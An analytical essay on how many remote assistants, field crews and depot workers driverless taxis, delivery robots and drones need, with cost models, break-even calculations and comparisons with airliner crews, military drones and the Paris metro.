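Few other robotaxi companies have given figures, and the figures count different things. Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for 30 cars per remote assistant by the end of that year. Chinese media reported in 2024 that Baidu's service in Wuhan had three cars per remote operator, and that these operators could take over the driving. Wong reports a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles for each member of remote operations staff, rising to 26 by 2035.

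| Fleet or estimate | Date | Vehicles per person | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 2023 | 15 to 20 | Driverless cars per remote assistant |
| Baidu | 2024 | 3 | Cars per remote operator |
| Pony.ai | 2025 | 30 | A target for the end of the year |
| Waymo | February 2026 | 43 | All cars per agent on duty |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | 6 | Cars per member of remote operations staff |
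| Goldman Sachs | 2035 | 26 | A forecast of the same ratio |
| Tesla and Aurora | 2026 | Undisclosed | |

Waymo in 2026 may have needed almost as many assistants per car as Cruise did in 2023, although the reported ratios suggest it needed less than half as many. If Cruise counted only cars on the road, the comparable figures are 17 to 24 cars per assistant for Waymo and 15 to 20 for Cruise. Cruise's chief executive at the time, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. With 15 to 20 cars each, Cruise's assistants would have been busy for 30% to 80% of their shifts, so the company's numbers are at least consistent with one another.

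Goldman's forecast of a rise from six vehicles per person to 26 by 2035 depends even more on who is counted. If the ratio is per employee, six is close to the eight calculated for Waymo, and 26 would mean about 140 cars for each person on duty. If it is per person on duty, Waymo had already passed the 2035 forecast in February 2026.

Goldman also expects the world's commercial robotaxi fleet to grow from about 7,000 vehicles in 2025 to roughly six million in 2035. If Goldman's ratios applied to the whole fleet, it would need about 1,200 remote staff in 2025 and 230,000 in 2035. Remote assistance could therefore employ many more people even as each car needs less of it.

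Tesla told Markey that it has a remote team in Austin and a backup team in Palo Alto, but did not say how many people work on either. A ratio for the remote teams would in any case have been a poor measure of Tesla's labour while its cars also carried safety monitors.

Aurora's trucks would be hard to compare with robotaxis even if the company published a ratio, because trucks on freeways travel faster than robotaxis in cities. If both need help once every 100 miles, a truck at 60 miles an hour needs it every hour and 40 minutes, while a robotaxi at 14 miles an hour needs it about every seven hours. If requests take equally long to handle, each moving truck takes up more than four times as much of the assistants' time. Aurora could therefore have fewer vehicles per assistant than Waymo even if its software needed help equally often per mile.

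### Delivery robots in Seoul and the United States

Unlike robotaxi companies, the South Korean food delivery service Baemin has published a before-and-after comparison. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that the service began in one district of Seoul in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20. One operator used to oversee two or three robots and can now oversee more than 20. Over the same period, human interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their initial level. The average distance per order grew by 17%, so interventions per kilometre probably fell to about a ninth.

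The ratio rose roughly seven- to tenfold, which closely matches the fall in interventions. But Woowa Brothers, which runs Baemin, attributes the gains to a change in supervision. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, and now the system gives them a task only when a robot needs help. This change could have raised the ratio a great deal even if the robots hadn't improved, and it gives people fewer chances to notice silent errors.

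The new ratio is about as large as the whole fleet, so it may mean that one person is on duty for all the robots. The robots also spend much of their time standing still. The fleet covers a little over 7,000 kilometres a month and operates 14 hours a day, or about 17 kilometres an hour in total. At a walking pace of five kilometres an hour, only three or four robots would be moving at once. Robots waiting at crossings or for customers can also need help, but supervising this fleet is still much lighter work than guiding 20 moving robots.

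The initial intervention rate is also unreliable. The robots covered only 56 kilometres in their first month, perhaps a few dozen deliveries, so a handful of unusual difficulties could have inflated it.

The 99.2% in Lee's headline is a share of distance. If a robot waits ten minutes for help at a blocked pavement and then moves two metres under human guidance, only the two metres count towards the human share. A company could therefore score very well by distance and still need a lot of human time. The share of operating hours in which a robot needed or was waiting for a person would be more useful for staffing.

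Trained remote operators monitor the delivery robots of Serve Robotics, an American company, and can step in. In December 2026, Serve announced new software that learns to move among pedestrians and replaces hand-written navigation rules. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that the early rollout cut interventions by a third overall and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. Serve has more than 2,000 robots, but these figures don't include a supervision ratio.

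The improvement's effect on staffing depends on whether Serve measured interventions per hour or per mile. If interventions fell by a third per hour and each took as long as before, one operator could handle about 50% more robots. If they fell by a third per mile, a robot going 50% faster would need help as often per hour as before (2/3 × 1.5 = 1). The operator could then handle no more robots in crowded places, although each robot would make more deliveries. Deliveries per operator-hour would show the gain in both cases.

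### Why a ratio might rise

Better software probably accounts for part of the increase in these ratios. Pony.ai's operators told Wong that cars used to stop behind a vehicle parked at the roadside and wait for guidance, but now usually drive around it. The cars can also pass street-cleaning trucks without guidance. Waymo reports in its letter that requests per mile have fallen materially, but gives no numbers. The companies benefit from saying their software has improved, but the operators' examples are specific, and people who answer the requests are well placed to notice which ones have stopped.

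A company can also raise its ratio by accepting worse service. The earlier fleet of 100 cars had 12 supervisors on duty, or 8.3 cars each, and fewer than one request in 100 had to wait. If the company cut the team to eight, the ratio would rise to 12.5, and about one request in six would wait, for a minute on average. Better software that reduced requests by 44% would allow the same rise with no loss of service. Someone who saw only the two ratios couldn't tell whether the software had improved or the service had worsened.

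Zoox deals with a shortage of assistants in another way, by monitoring how busy they are and making fewer robotaxis available to passengers if necessary. This is sensible and safer than leaving cars stuck in traffic, but passengers may wait longer for a ride. A ratio that counted the whole fleet would be the same whether those cars were working or parked.

Work can also move to people who aren't counted in the ratio. Pony.ai's operators now spend more of their time on seat belts, luggage and nervous passengers. If the company gave those calls to a separate customer service team, it would need fewer remote assistants per car but not necessarily fewer workers. Some of the work falls to people the companies don't pay. Rojas cites researchers who found online videos of seven pedestrians pushing stuck delivery robots, and during the San Francisco blackout the city's emergency services had to deal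 with stalled Waymos.

To separate these explanations, a company would have to report paid minutes per ride across all support jobs, how long vehicles waited for help, and how often assistants gave wrong answers, all for the same period as its ratio. If the ratio rose while paid minutes fell, and neither waits nor wrong answers increased, better automation would be the likely cause. Waymo already logs every interaction and measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, so it could publish much of this without collecting new data.

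## Adding up whether driverless road transport saves labour

A taxi company that switches to automated cars stops paying drivers. In return it has to pay remote assistants and roadside crews, do more work on each car at the depot, and buy the equipment that does the driving. For every hour that a car is in service, the switch saves

D − R/n − F/m − K

- D is the cost of employing a driver for an hour.
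- R is the cost of keeping one remote post filled for an hour, and n is the number of cars that share it.
- F is the cost of keeping one field post filled for an hour, and m is the number of cars that share it.
- K is everything else that automation adds per car-hour, including depot work, maintenance, sensors and software.

The break-even ratio is the value of n that makes the saving zero:

break-even n = R / (D − F/m − K)

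Suppose a driver costs $30 an hour and a remote or field post costs $40. If 20 cars share each field post, it adds $2 per car-hour. If equipment and depot work add another $8, the break-even ratio is 40/(30 − 2 − 8), or two cars per remote post. If equipment and depot work add $18 instead, the ratio is four. If they add $28, they and the field crews together cost as much as the driver, so the service can't break even however few remote assistants it employs.

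Counting hours of work instead of money gives a lower threshold. If each car-hour needs six minutes of depot work and three minutes of a field worker's time (60/20), that leaves 51 minutes of a driver's hour for remote assistance. The service uses less labour than drivers did once each remote post covers more than 60/51, or about 1.2, cars. With three cars per remote post and the $18 bill for equipment and depot work, the company would need less than half as much labour as before and still lose money. The labour count excludes the people who build the sensors and write the software.

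### A French model with ten cars

*Automated road transport systems* (2025), a working document published by DGITM, the French transport ministry's transport directorate, gives an account of this kind with all its assumptions. It compares a staffed service with an automated one that runs the same hours at the same frequency. Most of the costs are estimates for about 2030 that officials agreed with public transport companies. The calculation is for ten vehicles, with three employees for every post, whether driver, remote operator or field worker.

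| Item | Assumption for a passenger car | Euros per car per year |
|---|---|---|
| Driver pay avoided | Three drivers at €40,000 | 120,000 |
| Automation equipment | €50,000 spread over ten years | 5,000 |
| Software licence and updates | | 12,000 |
| Extra maintenance | 10% of the equipment's price | 5,000 |
| Extra depot work | One hour a day at a driver's wage | About 5,700 |
| Setting up the service | €300,000 spread over ten years and ten cars | 3,000 |
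| Remote post | Three operators at €50,000, plus desk and premises | 165,000 / n |
| Field post | Three workers at €60,000, including travel and equipment | 180,000 / m |

The equipment, software, maintenance, depot and set-up costs come to about €30,700, which leaves €89,300 of the driver's pay to cover the remote and field staff. If each remote operator and each field worker looks after the same number of cars, the service breaks even at 3.9 cars per worker (€345,000/€89,300).

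The next table gives the ministry's cost results for cars, with the number of jobs that its assumptions imply.

| Cars per remote operator and per field worker | Jobs for ten cars (30 with drivers) | Cost compared with the staffed service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 172% higher |
| 2 | 31 | 56% higher |
| 3 | 21 | 17% higher |
| 4 | 16 | 2% lower |
| 5 | 13 | 14% lower |
| 10 | 7 | 37% lower |

With three cars per worker, the automated service employs 30% fewer people but costs 17% more. The document cites research that puts the limit at five to nine vehicles per remote operator, so a service whose operators watch their cars may not achieve the 37% saving. Waymo already has about 17 to 24 moving cars for each agent on duty, because its agents only answer requests.

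Field staff matter as much as remote staff in this model. If each field worker covers ten cars, the service breaks even with 2.3 cars per remote operator. If each covers only two, field work costs €90,000 per car, slightly more than the €89,300 available, so the service can't break even however many cars each remote operator covers. A company could therefore publish a high ratio of cars to remote operators and still lose money.

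Automation saves a smaller share of the cost on buses, because the driver's pay is a smaller part of the total and the equipment costs €150,000 per vehicle instead of €50,000. With ten vehicles per worker, the saving is 15% for a 12-metre bus and 12% for one of 18 metres or more.

### Why fewer requests stop helping a small fleet

In a second version of the model, the ministry calculates team size from how often the cars need help. Each case takes a remote operator three minutes, and one in 20 also takes a field worker half an hour. The company chooses how much service time it is willing to lose when too many cars need help at once.

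| Requests per car-hour | Service time the company accepts losing | Remote posts | Field posts | Cost compared with the staffed service | Cost if other services share the field staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 4 | 3 | 19% higher | 12% lower |
| 1 | 0.1% | 3 | 3 | 9% higher | 22% lower |
| 1 | 1% | 2 | 2 | 13% lower | 33% lower |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 2 | 2 | 13% lower | 35% lower |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 2 | 1 | 24% lower | 35% lower |
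| 0.001 | 0.01% | 2 | 1 | 24% lower | 35% lower |

At one request per car-hour, automated cars cost 19% more than staffed ones under the strictest service target. At one request per ten car-hours, they cost 13% less under that target and 24% less under a slightly looser one. At one request per 100 car-hours, the saving is 24% under the strictest target too, and making requests even rarer saves nothing more under either target.

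The remote team can't have fewer than two people on duty. A 2022 French decree requires an operator and a supervisor, and in the model a second person must look after the other cars while the first helps one. If ten cars each needed help once in ten hours, a team of two would be busy about 2.5% of the time. Better software would reduce that percentage, but the company would still pay €330,000 a year for the two posts. That is €33,000 per car, or more than a quarter of the driver's pay.

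A small fleet in this position saves more by adding cars than by improving them. By the ministry's method, 100 cars, each sending one request for help every ten hours, need three remote posts and two field posts if the company accepts losing 1% of its service time. At the ministry's prices, the saving is then about 56%, compared with 24% for ten such cars. This assumes that all 100 cars work close enough together to share the field crews.

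The ministry's staffing figures are probably too low for its own rule. Under that rule, the service stops when every remote operator is busy, but the figures fit a looser rule, under which it stops only when more cars need help than there are operators. With one request per car-hour and two operators, both operators are busy about 8% of the time, while more than two cars need help about 1% of the time. Following the stated rule would add one remote post in the most demanding cases. Each extra post adds about 11 percentage points to the cost, so the strictest case would cost about 30% more than the staffed service instead of 19% more.

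Sharing the field staff makes an even larger difference. In the strictest case, the company pays for three field posts, although the field work takes up only a quarter of one person's time on average. If the company could borrow workers from a bus company and pay only for the hours it used, the 19% extra cost would become a 12% saving. This would work only if the bus company's staff could do the job and were free when an automated car needed them.

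### Diminishing returns from a higher ratio

Remote supervision costs R/n per car-hour, so each car added per supervisor saves less than the one before. If a post costs $40 an hour, going from one car per supervisor to two saves $20 per car-hour, going from five to ten saves $4, and going from 50 to 100 saves 40 cents.

Nunes and Hernandez (2020), in *Autonomous taxis & public health*, asked whether robotaxis could become as cheap as driving one's own car. Niedermeyer (2019), in *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis*, reports that an earlier draft of that paper put the cost of a robotaxi in San Francisco at $1.58 to $6.01 a mile, compared with 72 cents for a private car. The draft allowed $211,662 a year for remote oversight, which is about $24 for every hour of the year, or one person on duty day and night. Adding taxis beyond about ten brought little further benefit.

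The draft also included $250,000 for a taxi licence. Waymo operates without one, so the draft's figures are too high for a company like it. In the published version, Nunes and Hernandez found that robotaxis with one rider per trip would match the cost of private cars only if their utilisation rose from 52% to 100% and the company's profit fell from 27 cents a mile to 17. No taxi can reach 100%, because it has to drive between passengers. If riders shared the cars, raising the average number on board from 1.67 to 2.2 would bring fares down to the cost of a private car.

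*Estimating the energy impact of electric, autonomous taxis* (Nunes, Huh and colleagues, 2021) calculates fares for six stages of technical progress, numbered from 5 to 50. These numbers are almost certainly vehicles per supervisor, because a 5% change in the cost of oversight changes the fare half as much at stage 10 as at stage 5, and about a tenth as much at stage 50, as would happen if that many taxis shared the cost.

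| Vehicles per supervisor | Fare per mile | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.24 | |
| 10 | $1.79 | 45 cents |
| 25 | $1.52 | 27 cents |
| 50 | $1.42 | 10 cents |

The formula $1.33 + $4.55/n, where n is the number of vehicles per supervisor, reproduces these fares to within a cent. At 50 vehicles per supervisor, oversight accounts for only about 9 cents of the fare, which is the most that removing supervisors could save. The study's sensitivity figures imply an oversight cost about twice as high, so the exact amounts are doubtful, but on either estimate doubling the number of vehicles per supervisor halves that cost.

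All of these fares are well below the study's figure of $3.55 a mile for a conventional taxi, but above its 95 cents for a private car. Once a supervisor covers 50 vehicles, the company gains more from filling its cars than from reducing supervision further. Raising utilisation from 52% to 54.6% would cut the fare by about 7 cents a mile, nearly as much as eliminating supervision. Waymo could raise utilisation much more than that in California, where its cars drive almost half their miles empty.

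### What Waymo's remote team costs

Each hour of a Waymo agent's time supports about 340 miles of driving, as calculated earlier. Assuming an agent costs $30 an hour, remote assistance costs about 9 cents a mile. At the same hourly cost, a driver averaging 14 to 20 miles an hour would cost between $1.50 and $2.14 a mile.

The 9 cents covers only the hours agents spend on duty. Paying for holidays, sickness and breaks, at the rates assumed earlier, raises it to about 11 cents. If half the miles are empty, that is 22 cents for each mile with a passenger. MITRE (2025), an American non-profit research organisation, treats rider and customer support as a separate function in an operations centre, so the 9 cents may leave out some of that work. It certainly leaves out the roadside crews and the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

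Waymo doesn't publish how many such workers it has. If there were 1,000 in February 2026, each working 40 hours a week at the same $30, they would have cost 30 cents a mile, more than three times as much as the agents on duty. They would also have added six minutes of work per ride to the agents' 1.8, for a total of 7.8 minutes. Waymo's cars drove ten miles per ride, including empty miles, which would have taken a driver 30 to 43 minutes. The company would therefore still have saved about three quarters of the labour.

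Waymo would have needed about 4,700 of these workers for its 3,000 cars to use as much labour as drivers would have. It seems unlikely to have had that many, and the true threshold is probably higher because a taxi driver is also at work while waiting for a fare. The comparison leaves out Waymo's engineers, whose number doesn't depend on how many rides the cars give. Their cost per ride may be high today, but it will shrink if the fleet grows faster than the engineering staff.

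### Why a ride can still cost more than an Uber

A company that saves most of a driver's labour may not charge less. Carscoops warned in August 2026 that a Zoox ride could cost more than an Uber (*Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver*).

Part of the explanation is that a robotaxi company has to buy its cars, while Uber's drivers bring their own. *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026), a paper from the Eno Center for Transportation, an American policy institute, points out that this makes it expensive to have enough robotaxis for the busiest hours. Uber can raise its prices at busy times to attract more drivers, who go home when demand falls. A robotaxi company has the same number of cars all week and keeps paying for them when they are parked.

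Suppose a robotaxi costs $120 a day whether or not it is used, and saves $20 for each hour that it replaces a driver. It has to work six hours a day to break even. An extra car bought for a two-hour evening peak would save only $40 of its $120 daily cost. The company would do better to buy enough cars for the demand that lasts most of the day and leave the rest to people driving their own cars. The Eno Center for Transportation recommends such a mixture, with robotaxis and human drivers available through the same app. Uber and Lyft would benefit from that arrangement, but their interest in it doesn't affect the economic argument.

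Cleaning and other services add to the cost. *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services*, a 2018 study in the journal *Transport Policy*, concluded that service costs would become the largest expense for shared driverless fleets. A robotaxi has no driver to wipe up a spilled drink between fares, so it may have to return to the depot without a passenger.

Fares also depend on what passengers will pay. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a paid, invitation-only monthly membership whose benefits include priority pickups and 10% credit on rides. Passengers would have little reason to pay for priority if a car were always available immediately, so Waymo probably has more demand than cars at some times. If so, cutting fares would lengthen waits, and Waymo has no commercial reason to cut them until it has more cars.

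Nunes and colleagues calculated that if a company charged the conventional taxi fare of $3.55 a mile, its profit would rise from 27 cents a mile to between 95 cents and $1.38. The labour saving would be as large as with lower fares, but passengers would get none of it. High fares are therefore weak evidence that robotaxis need a lot of hidden labour.

### Where the driver's work goes

Driving is only part of a taxi driver's job. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking*, took 11 rides in robotaxis and interviewed 13 specialists to find out who does the rest. Technicians clean and charge the cars, an app collects the fare, and a remote assistant answers passengers' questions. Field staff deal with accidents and talk to the police. They found nobody who had taken over the job of helping passengers inside the car, such as those with disabilities, although some companies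 were designing automatic ramps and wheelchair restraints.

Remote operators now provide some of this help. Wong describes a passenger who arrived in heavy rain in Guangzhou and could no longer change the destination on the car's screen, so they called an operator and asked to be taken closer to a shop. In a taxi, they could have just asked the driver. These operators can't lift a suitcase or steady someone getting out of the car. If a company saves labour by no longer offering that help, the passenger or a relative has to do the work, or the passenger can't travel.

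Putting an attendant in every car would solve this but eliminate most of the labour saving. Kaplan's dissertation, *AI Behind the Wheel*, surveyed 1,694 people around Washington, D.C., in 2021 and found that they were on average willing to pay extra for an automated ride only if it had an attendant. Few could have tried a driverless taxi by then. Waymo has since reached more than 400,000 rides a week without attendants, so many passengers evidently don't need one, but that figure excludes people who can't ride without help.

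In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) built cost models of a taxi company and a robotaxi company from interviews with 27 specialists, company documents and their own observations. They estimated that moving work from taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, and that the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. Labour was still a significant cost for the robotaxi company, but its total operating costs were lower than the taxi company's.

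That estimate is close to the French model's, in which five to ten cars per worker reduces the number of jobs by 55% to 75%. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both depend on assumptions about how many cars each worker can support, and Kaplan and colleagues found that costs are highly sensitive to this number when it is low. But in both estimates, automation removes more than half the work, though far from all of it.

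Higher pay offsets some of the saving. If the remaining workers earned 25% more than drivers, as remote operators do in the French model, the wage bill would fall by 46% to 70%. Restoring the original number of jobs would require 2.3 to 4.2 times as many rides as before. Even then, many of the new jobs would go to different people, because a driver can't necessarily repair sensors or move to the city where the remote team works.

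Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has argued that robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs because people will still have to change tyres and calibrate sensors (Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*). Those jobs are real, but the total number of jobs could still fall. If a robotaxi service needed as many technicians and operators as a conventional taxi service needs drivers, it would save no labour, and Waymo would have little reason to build it.

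*Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Waymo may be the cause, but a comparison over time can't separate its effect from other changes, such as weaker demand or more people signing up to drive. A comparison with similar cities that have no robotaxis would be more convincing.

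The boundaries between jobs are changing too. In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) describe three patterns in how tasks regroup: distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. The driver's old tasks have been distributed among technicians, assistants and field crews. The assistant's job consolidates others by combining passenger calls with advice to the car. Confirming what is on the road so that the software can continue looks like scaffolding, because a person supports a task that the machine mostly performs. Kaplan and colleagues argue that researchers who look only at driving miss these changes elsewhere in the system.

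### Savings that don't come from better automation

A company can sometimes employ fewer drivers even if its vehicles can't drive themselves. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, simulated Dutch lorries that people drove remotely the whole way. While one lorry loaded or unloaded, its remote driver could switch to another. The fleet needed no more than 0.6 drivers per lorry to finish every trip without delay, and as few as 0.4 with small delays, which would save 40% to 60% of the driving labour.

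Remote driving works better for these lorries than for taxis because lorries spend so much time parked at warehouses. Madadi and colleagues cite an estimate that remote driving could reduce the number of taxi drivers by at most 27%. Their own simulation covers only the driving part of a lorry driver's job. If drivers usually help with loading, someone at the warehouse would have to take over that work, and the saving would be smaller.

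Moving remote work to a country with lower wages also cuts costs, but it saves no labour. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Assuming they cost $10 an hour and the American agents cost $30, the average cost would fall from 9 cents a mile to 6, saving about $6 million a year at February's fleet size.

Low wages can make a poorly automated service profitable. In the example at the start, a remote post cost $40 an hour and the break-even ratio was two. If the post cost $15, the break-even ratio would be 0.75, so the company could save money with one remote worker for every car. The service would use more labour than ordinary taxis, because it would also need field and depot staff. So a profit doesn't prove that automation has saved labour, and a study of labour should count hours as well as wages.

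Offshoring changes who gets the remaining jobs. Field crews and depot workers have to live near the cars, but a city can lose its drivers' jobs without gaining any of the remote ones. Offshoring saves Waymo perhaps 3 cents a mile, which is small compared with the cost of a driver, so its service doesn't depend on cheap overseas labour. A city could require the remote work to be done locally without making robotaxis much more expensive, although a separate team for every city would lose the advantages of a large shared one.

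### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies that are just good enough for companies to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers they replace. Automation normally displaces people from the tasks that machines take over, but it also makes goods and services cheaper, which leaves customers with more to spend and creates demand for other work. A so-so technology displaces as many people as a better one but creates much less new demand.

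In the French model, an automated service at the break-even ratio of 3.9 cars per worker employs 17 people instead of 30 and costs the same as before. Thirteen people lose their jobs, but passengers get no cheaper rides because the money saved goes on equipment, software and better-paid staff. With ten cars per worker, 23 people lose their jobs, but the service costs 37% less. This is better for the economy as a whole, despite the greater job losses, because the savings can be spent on something else.

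On the illustrative figures above, Waymo's service would save about three quarters of the work, so it would not be so-so in its use of labour. Whether it is so-so overall depends on the cost of its cars, sensors and engineers, which the company hasn't published in full. A small operator with ten cars and two remote staff on duty day and night is much closer to being so-so.

Better safety could justify a service that saves no money. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, preventing nearly all deaths at the average American rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles would be worth about 15 cents a mile, more than Waymo's remote team costs. The value would be lower on city streets where deaths are rarer than average, and higher if injuries were included. A comparison of operating costs omits this benefit because it goes mostly to people who would otherwise have been hurt.

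A productive service can also do little for employment if its owner keeps the gains, because Acemoglu and Restrepo's second effect works mainly through lower prices and new spending. If robotaxi companies charge as much as Uber while they have too few cars to meet demand, drivers lose work immediately, but passengers don't get most of the benefit until competition or larger fleets bring fares down.

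## Comparing aircraft, drones, trains and control rooms

Airlines, metros and power companies were deciding how many people to keep at the controls decades before robotaxis carried passengers. Their experience can test the reasoning so far, which implies that one person can supervise many machines if each can wait safely for help, but only a few if they can't.

### Airliners: from three people to two

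Many early jet airliners had a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and looked after the engines, fuel and electrical systems. As automation took over that work, manufacturers began designing cockpits for two people, but pilots' unions resisted. United Airlines received its first Boeing 737 in February 1968 and had to fly 737s with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

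In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force to decide whether two pilots were enough for the DC-9-80, which American regulators had just approved for a crew of two, and for later jets. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) set out both cases in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. The main pilots' union, ALPA, wanted a third person to share the work at busy moments, look out for other aircraft and help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers, airlines and some other pilots replied that automation had removed most of the third person's work, and that someone with little to do could distract the others.

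The task force decided that safety did not justify a third crew member. Aircraft with two-person crews made 42% of American airline passenger departures in 1980. Neither they nor aircraft with three-person crews had a fatal accident, so that year's record couldn't show which crew was safer. About 1.7 million flights without a fatal accident are consistent with a true rate as high as one in 560,000. The longer record was more useful because accident rates had fallen while two-person jets spread, although McLucas and colleagues did not claim that one caused the other.

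According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, the union dropped its objection to two-person crews only after tests had shown that two people were enough. Going from three people to two cut cockpit labour by a third per flight, and each pilot still had a colleague to check their work.

### One pilot during cruise

Manufacturers now propose letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Very long flights carry a third or fourth pilot so that pilots can rest while two remain at the controls. If two pilots could take turns instead, a flight that needs three today would need one-third less pilot labour.

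The industry argues that autopilots already do most of the flying in cruise, and that new equipment could detect a pilot's collapse and keep the aircraft stable until the other pilot arrived. Pilots also fly alone today for up to 45 minutes while a colleague naps. EASA, the European aviation regulator, says it is studying the idea partly because it could improve safety and efficiency.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on a survey of European pilots, earlier research and two simulator experiments. The regulator commissioned the study from Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The plan they tested left one pilot alone for 150 minutes at a time.

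In an older experiment, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice when a colleague feigned subtle incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect this as well as a person. If cabin crew checked the cockpit every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

Collapses are very rare, however. Goodall used a rate of one per 4.3 million hours for airline pilots. At that rate, with five hours of solo flying per trip, a pilot would collapse while alone about once in 860,000 trips. Drowsiness is a much more common danger. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

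The sleeping pilot is also a poor backup. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people have only 15 to 30 seconds to act usefully, and the sleeper would have to wake and put on a mask in that time. The simulator crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

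A lone pilot has nobody to catch mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, one chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only after the second pilot returned. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average and would spend two and a half hours alone.

The researchers concluded that nobody can currently show that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two. EASA accepted this, and AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants new cockpit technology and more research before it proceeds. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that anyone could ever reduce the added risks to a tolerable level.

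The study supports the regulator's position better than the federation's. Few crews took part in the sleep experiment, and the researchers could not assess how well the new equipment would work because manufacturers had not given them details of it. But a company that wants to remove a safeguard should have to show that its replacement works, and the manufacturers have not done so.

The labour saving is also uncertain. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit because they assumed the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. Airlines would then pay for new equipment and training without being able to fly longer routes with two pilots. The proposal reduces the number of pilots needed only if regulators also relax those limits.

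### Military drones

The US Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones have no crew on board, but keeping one over an area day and night took about 170 people in the early 2010s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A later article in the same magazine put the number at roughly 180 and reported that the Air Force had reached its goal of 65 simultaneous patrols. At that rate, they would need about 11,700 people.

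Each patrol used several aircraft, so that one could replace another. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists 14 pilots, 14 operators for cameras and other sensors, 77 maintenance workers and a video crew of 30, along with intelligence specialists and managers. Replacing every pilot and sensor operator with software would have cut a patrol of 180 people by only about a sixth.

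A crewed aircraft on the same mission would also have needed most of these people, since somebody has to repair the aircraft and study its pictures. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft protected the pilot and allowed longer flights, but someone on the ground still had to fly it, so "unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard. The large crews are therefore weak evidence that automation creates hidden work.

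The larger Global Hawk needed about 260 people per patrol, including about 160 imagery analysts. Better autopilots don't reduce the analysts' work, and an aircraft that collects more images increases it.

Training also takes people. *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a report by the US government's audit agency, GAO, found that the Air Force had been short of drone instructors since 2016 and had underestimated how many it needed. The Air Force plans to keep 140 Reapers until 2035 and may give them more autonomy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*.

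### Delivery drones

At the other extreme, Australia's aviation regulator has authorised the delivery company Wing to have one pilot oversee 50 drones in Logan City, near Brisbane, according to JLW Newsletter's *Logistics & Drone Delivery*. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a high number, so the figure is worth checking against the approval itself before planning around it.

The fan-out formula implies that one pilot can handle 50 drones if each flies without help for at least 49 times as long as the pilot spends on a problem. If each problem takes one minute, each drone can need help at most once in about 50 minutes of flying, and in practice the limit would be much lower.

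Low weight makes this ratio easier to accept. According to figures collected by DroneXL, Wing's smaller model weighs 14 pounds, a Zipline drone weighs 55 and has a parachute, and Amazon's drone weighs 78 and has no parachute. A falling 14-pound drone could badly hurt someone, but it can't kill hundreds of people. A ratio acceptable for Wing may not be acceptable for Amazon's heavier drone.

According to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, American companies need an air carrier certificate to deliver packages by drone, plus an exemption or waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight. Some approvals save labour that the number of drones per pilot doesn't measure. Daleo's *Zipline Drone Delivery Secures Latest BVLOS Approval in Wave of FAA Exemptions* reports that Zipline gained permission to stop using visual observers, who watched its flights from the ground. Before that, even a pilot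 with many drones would have needed other people along the route.

Drone companies sharing airspace sometimes called or texted one another about nearby flights, according to The Robot Report. The American regulator has since authorised Wing and Zipline to share airspace around Dallas under an industry-run system that it oversees. Without such a system, coordinating flights would quickly become more work. DroneXL's *Amazon Wants 500 Drone Cities. Washington Cleared the Runway* reports that Zipline made its second million deliveries in 699 days, an average of about 1,430 a day.

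The effect on total staff is harder to judge, because a pilot ratio excludes the people who load parcels and repair drones. Suppose one pilot supervises 50 drones that make 100 deliveries an hour, and a driver in a van makes ten. The drones replace ten drivers, so the company saves labour only if it needs fewer than nine ground workers besides the pilot. If customers live far apart and a driver manages only three deliveries an hour, the company could employ up to 32 ground workers and still save labour.

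### Driverless metros

The Paris metro kept drivers in its cabs long after it automated driving. By 1979, 90% of the network had automatic driving, according to *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique* (2026), a promotional booklet from the operator, RATP. Drivers stayed to work the doors, watch the track and deal with surprises. The first Paris line to run without staff on board opened in 1998.

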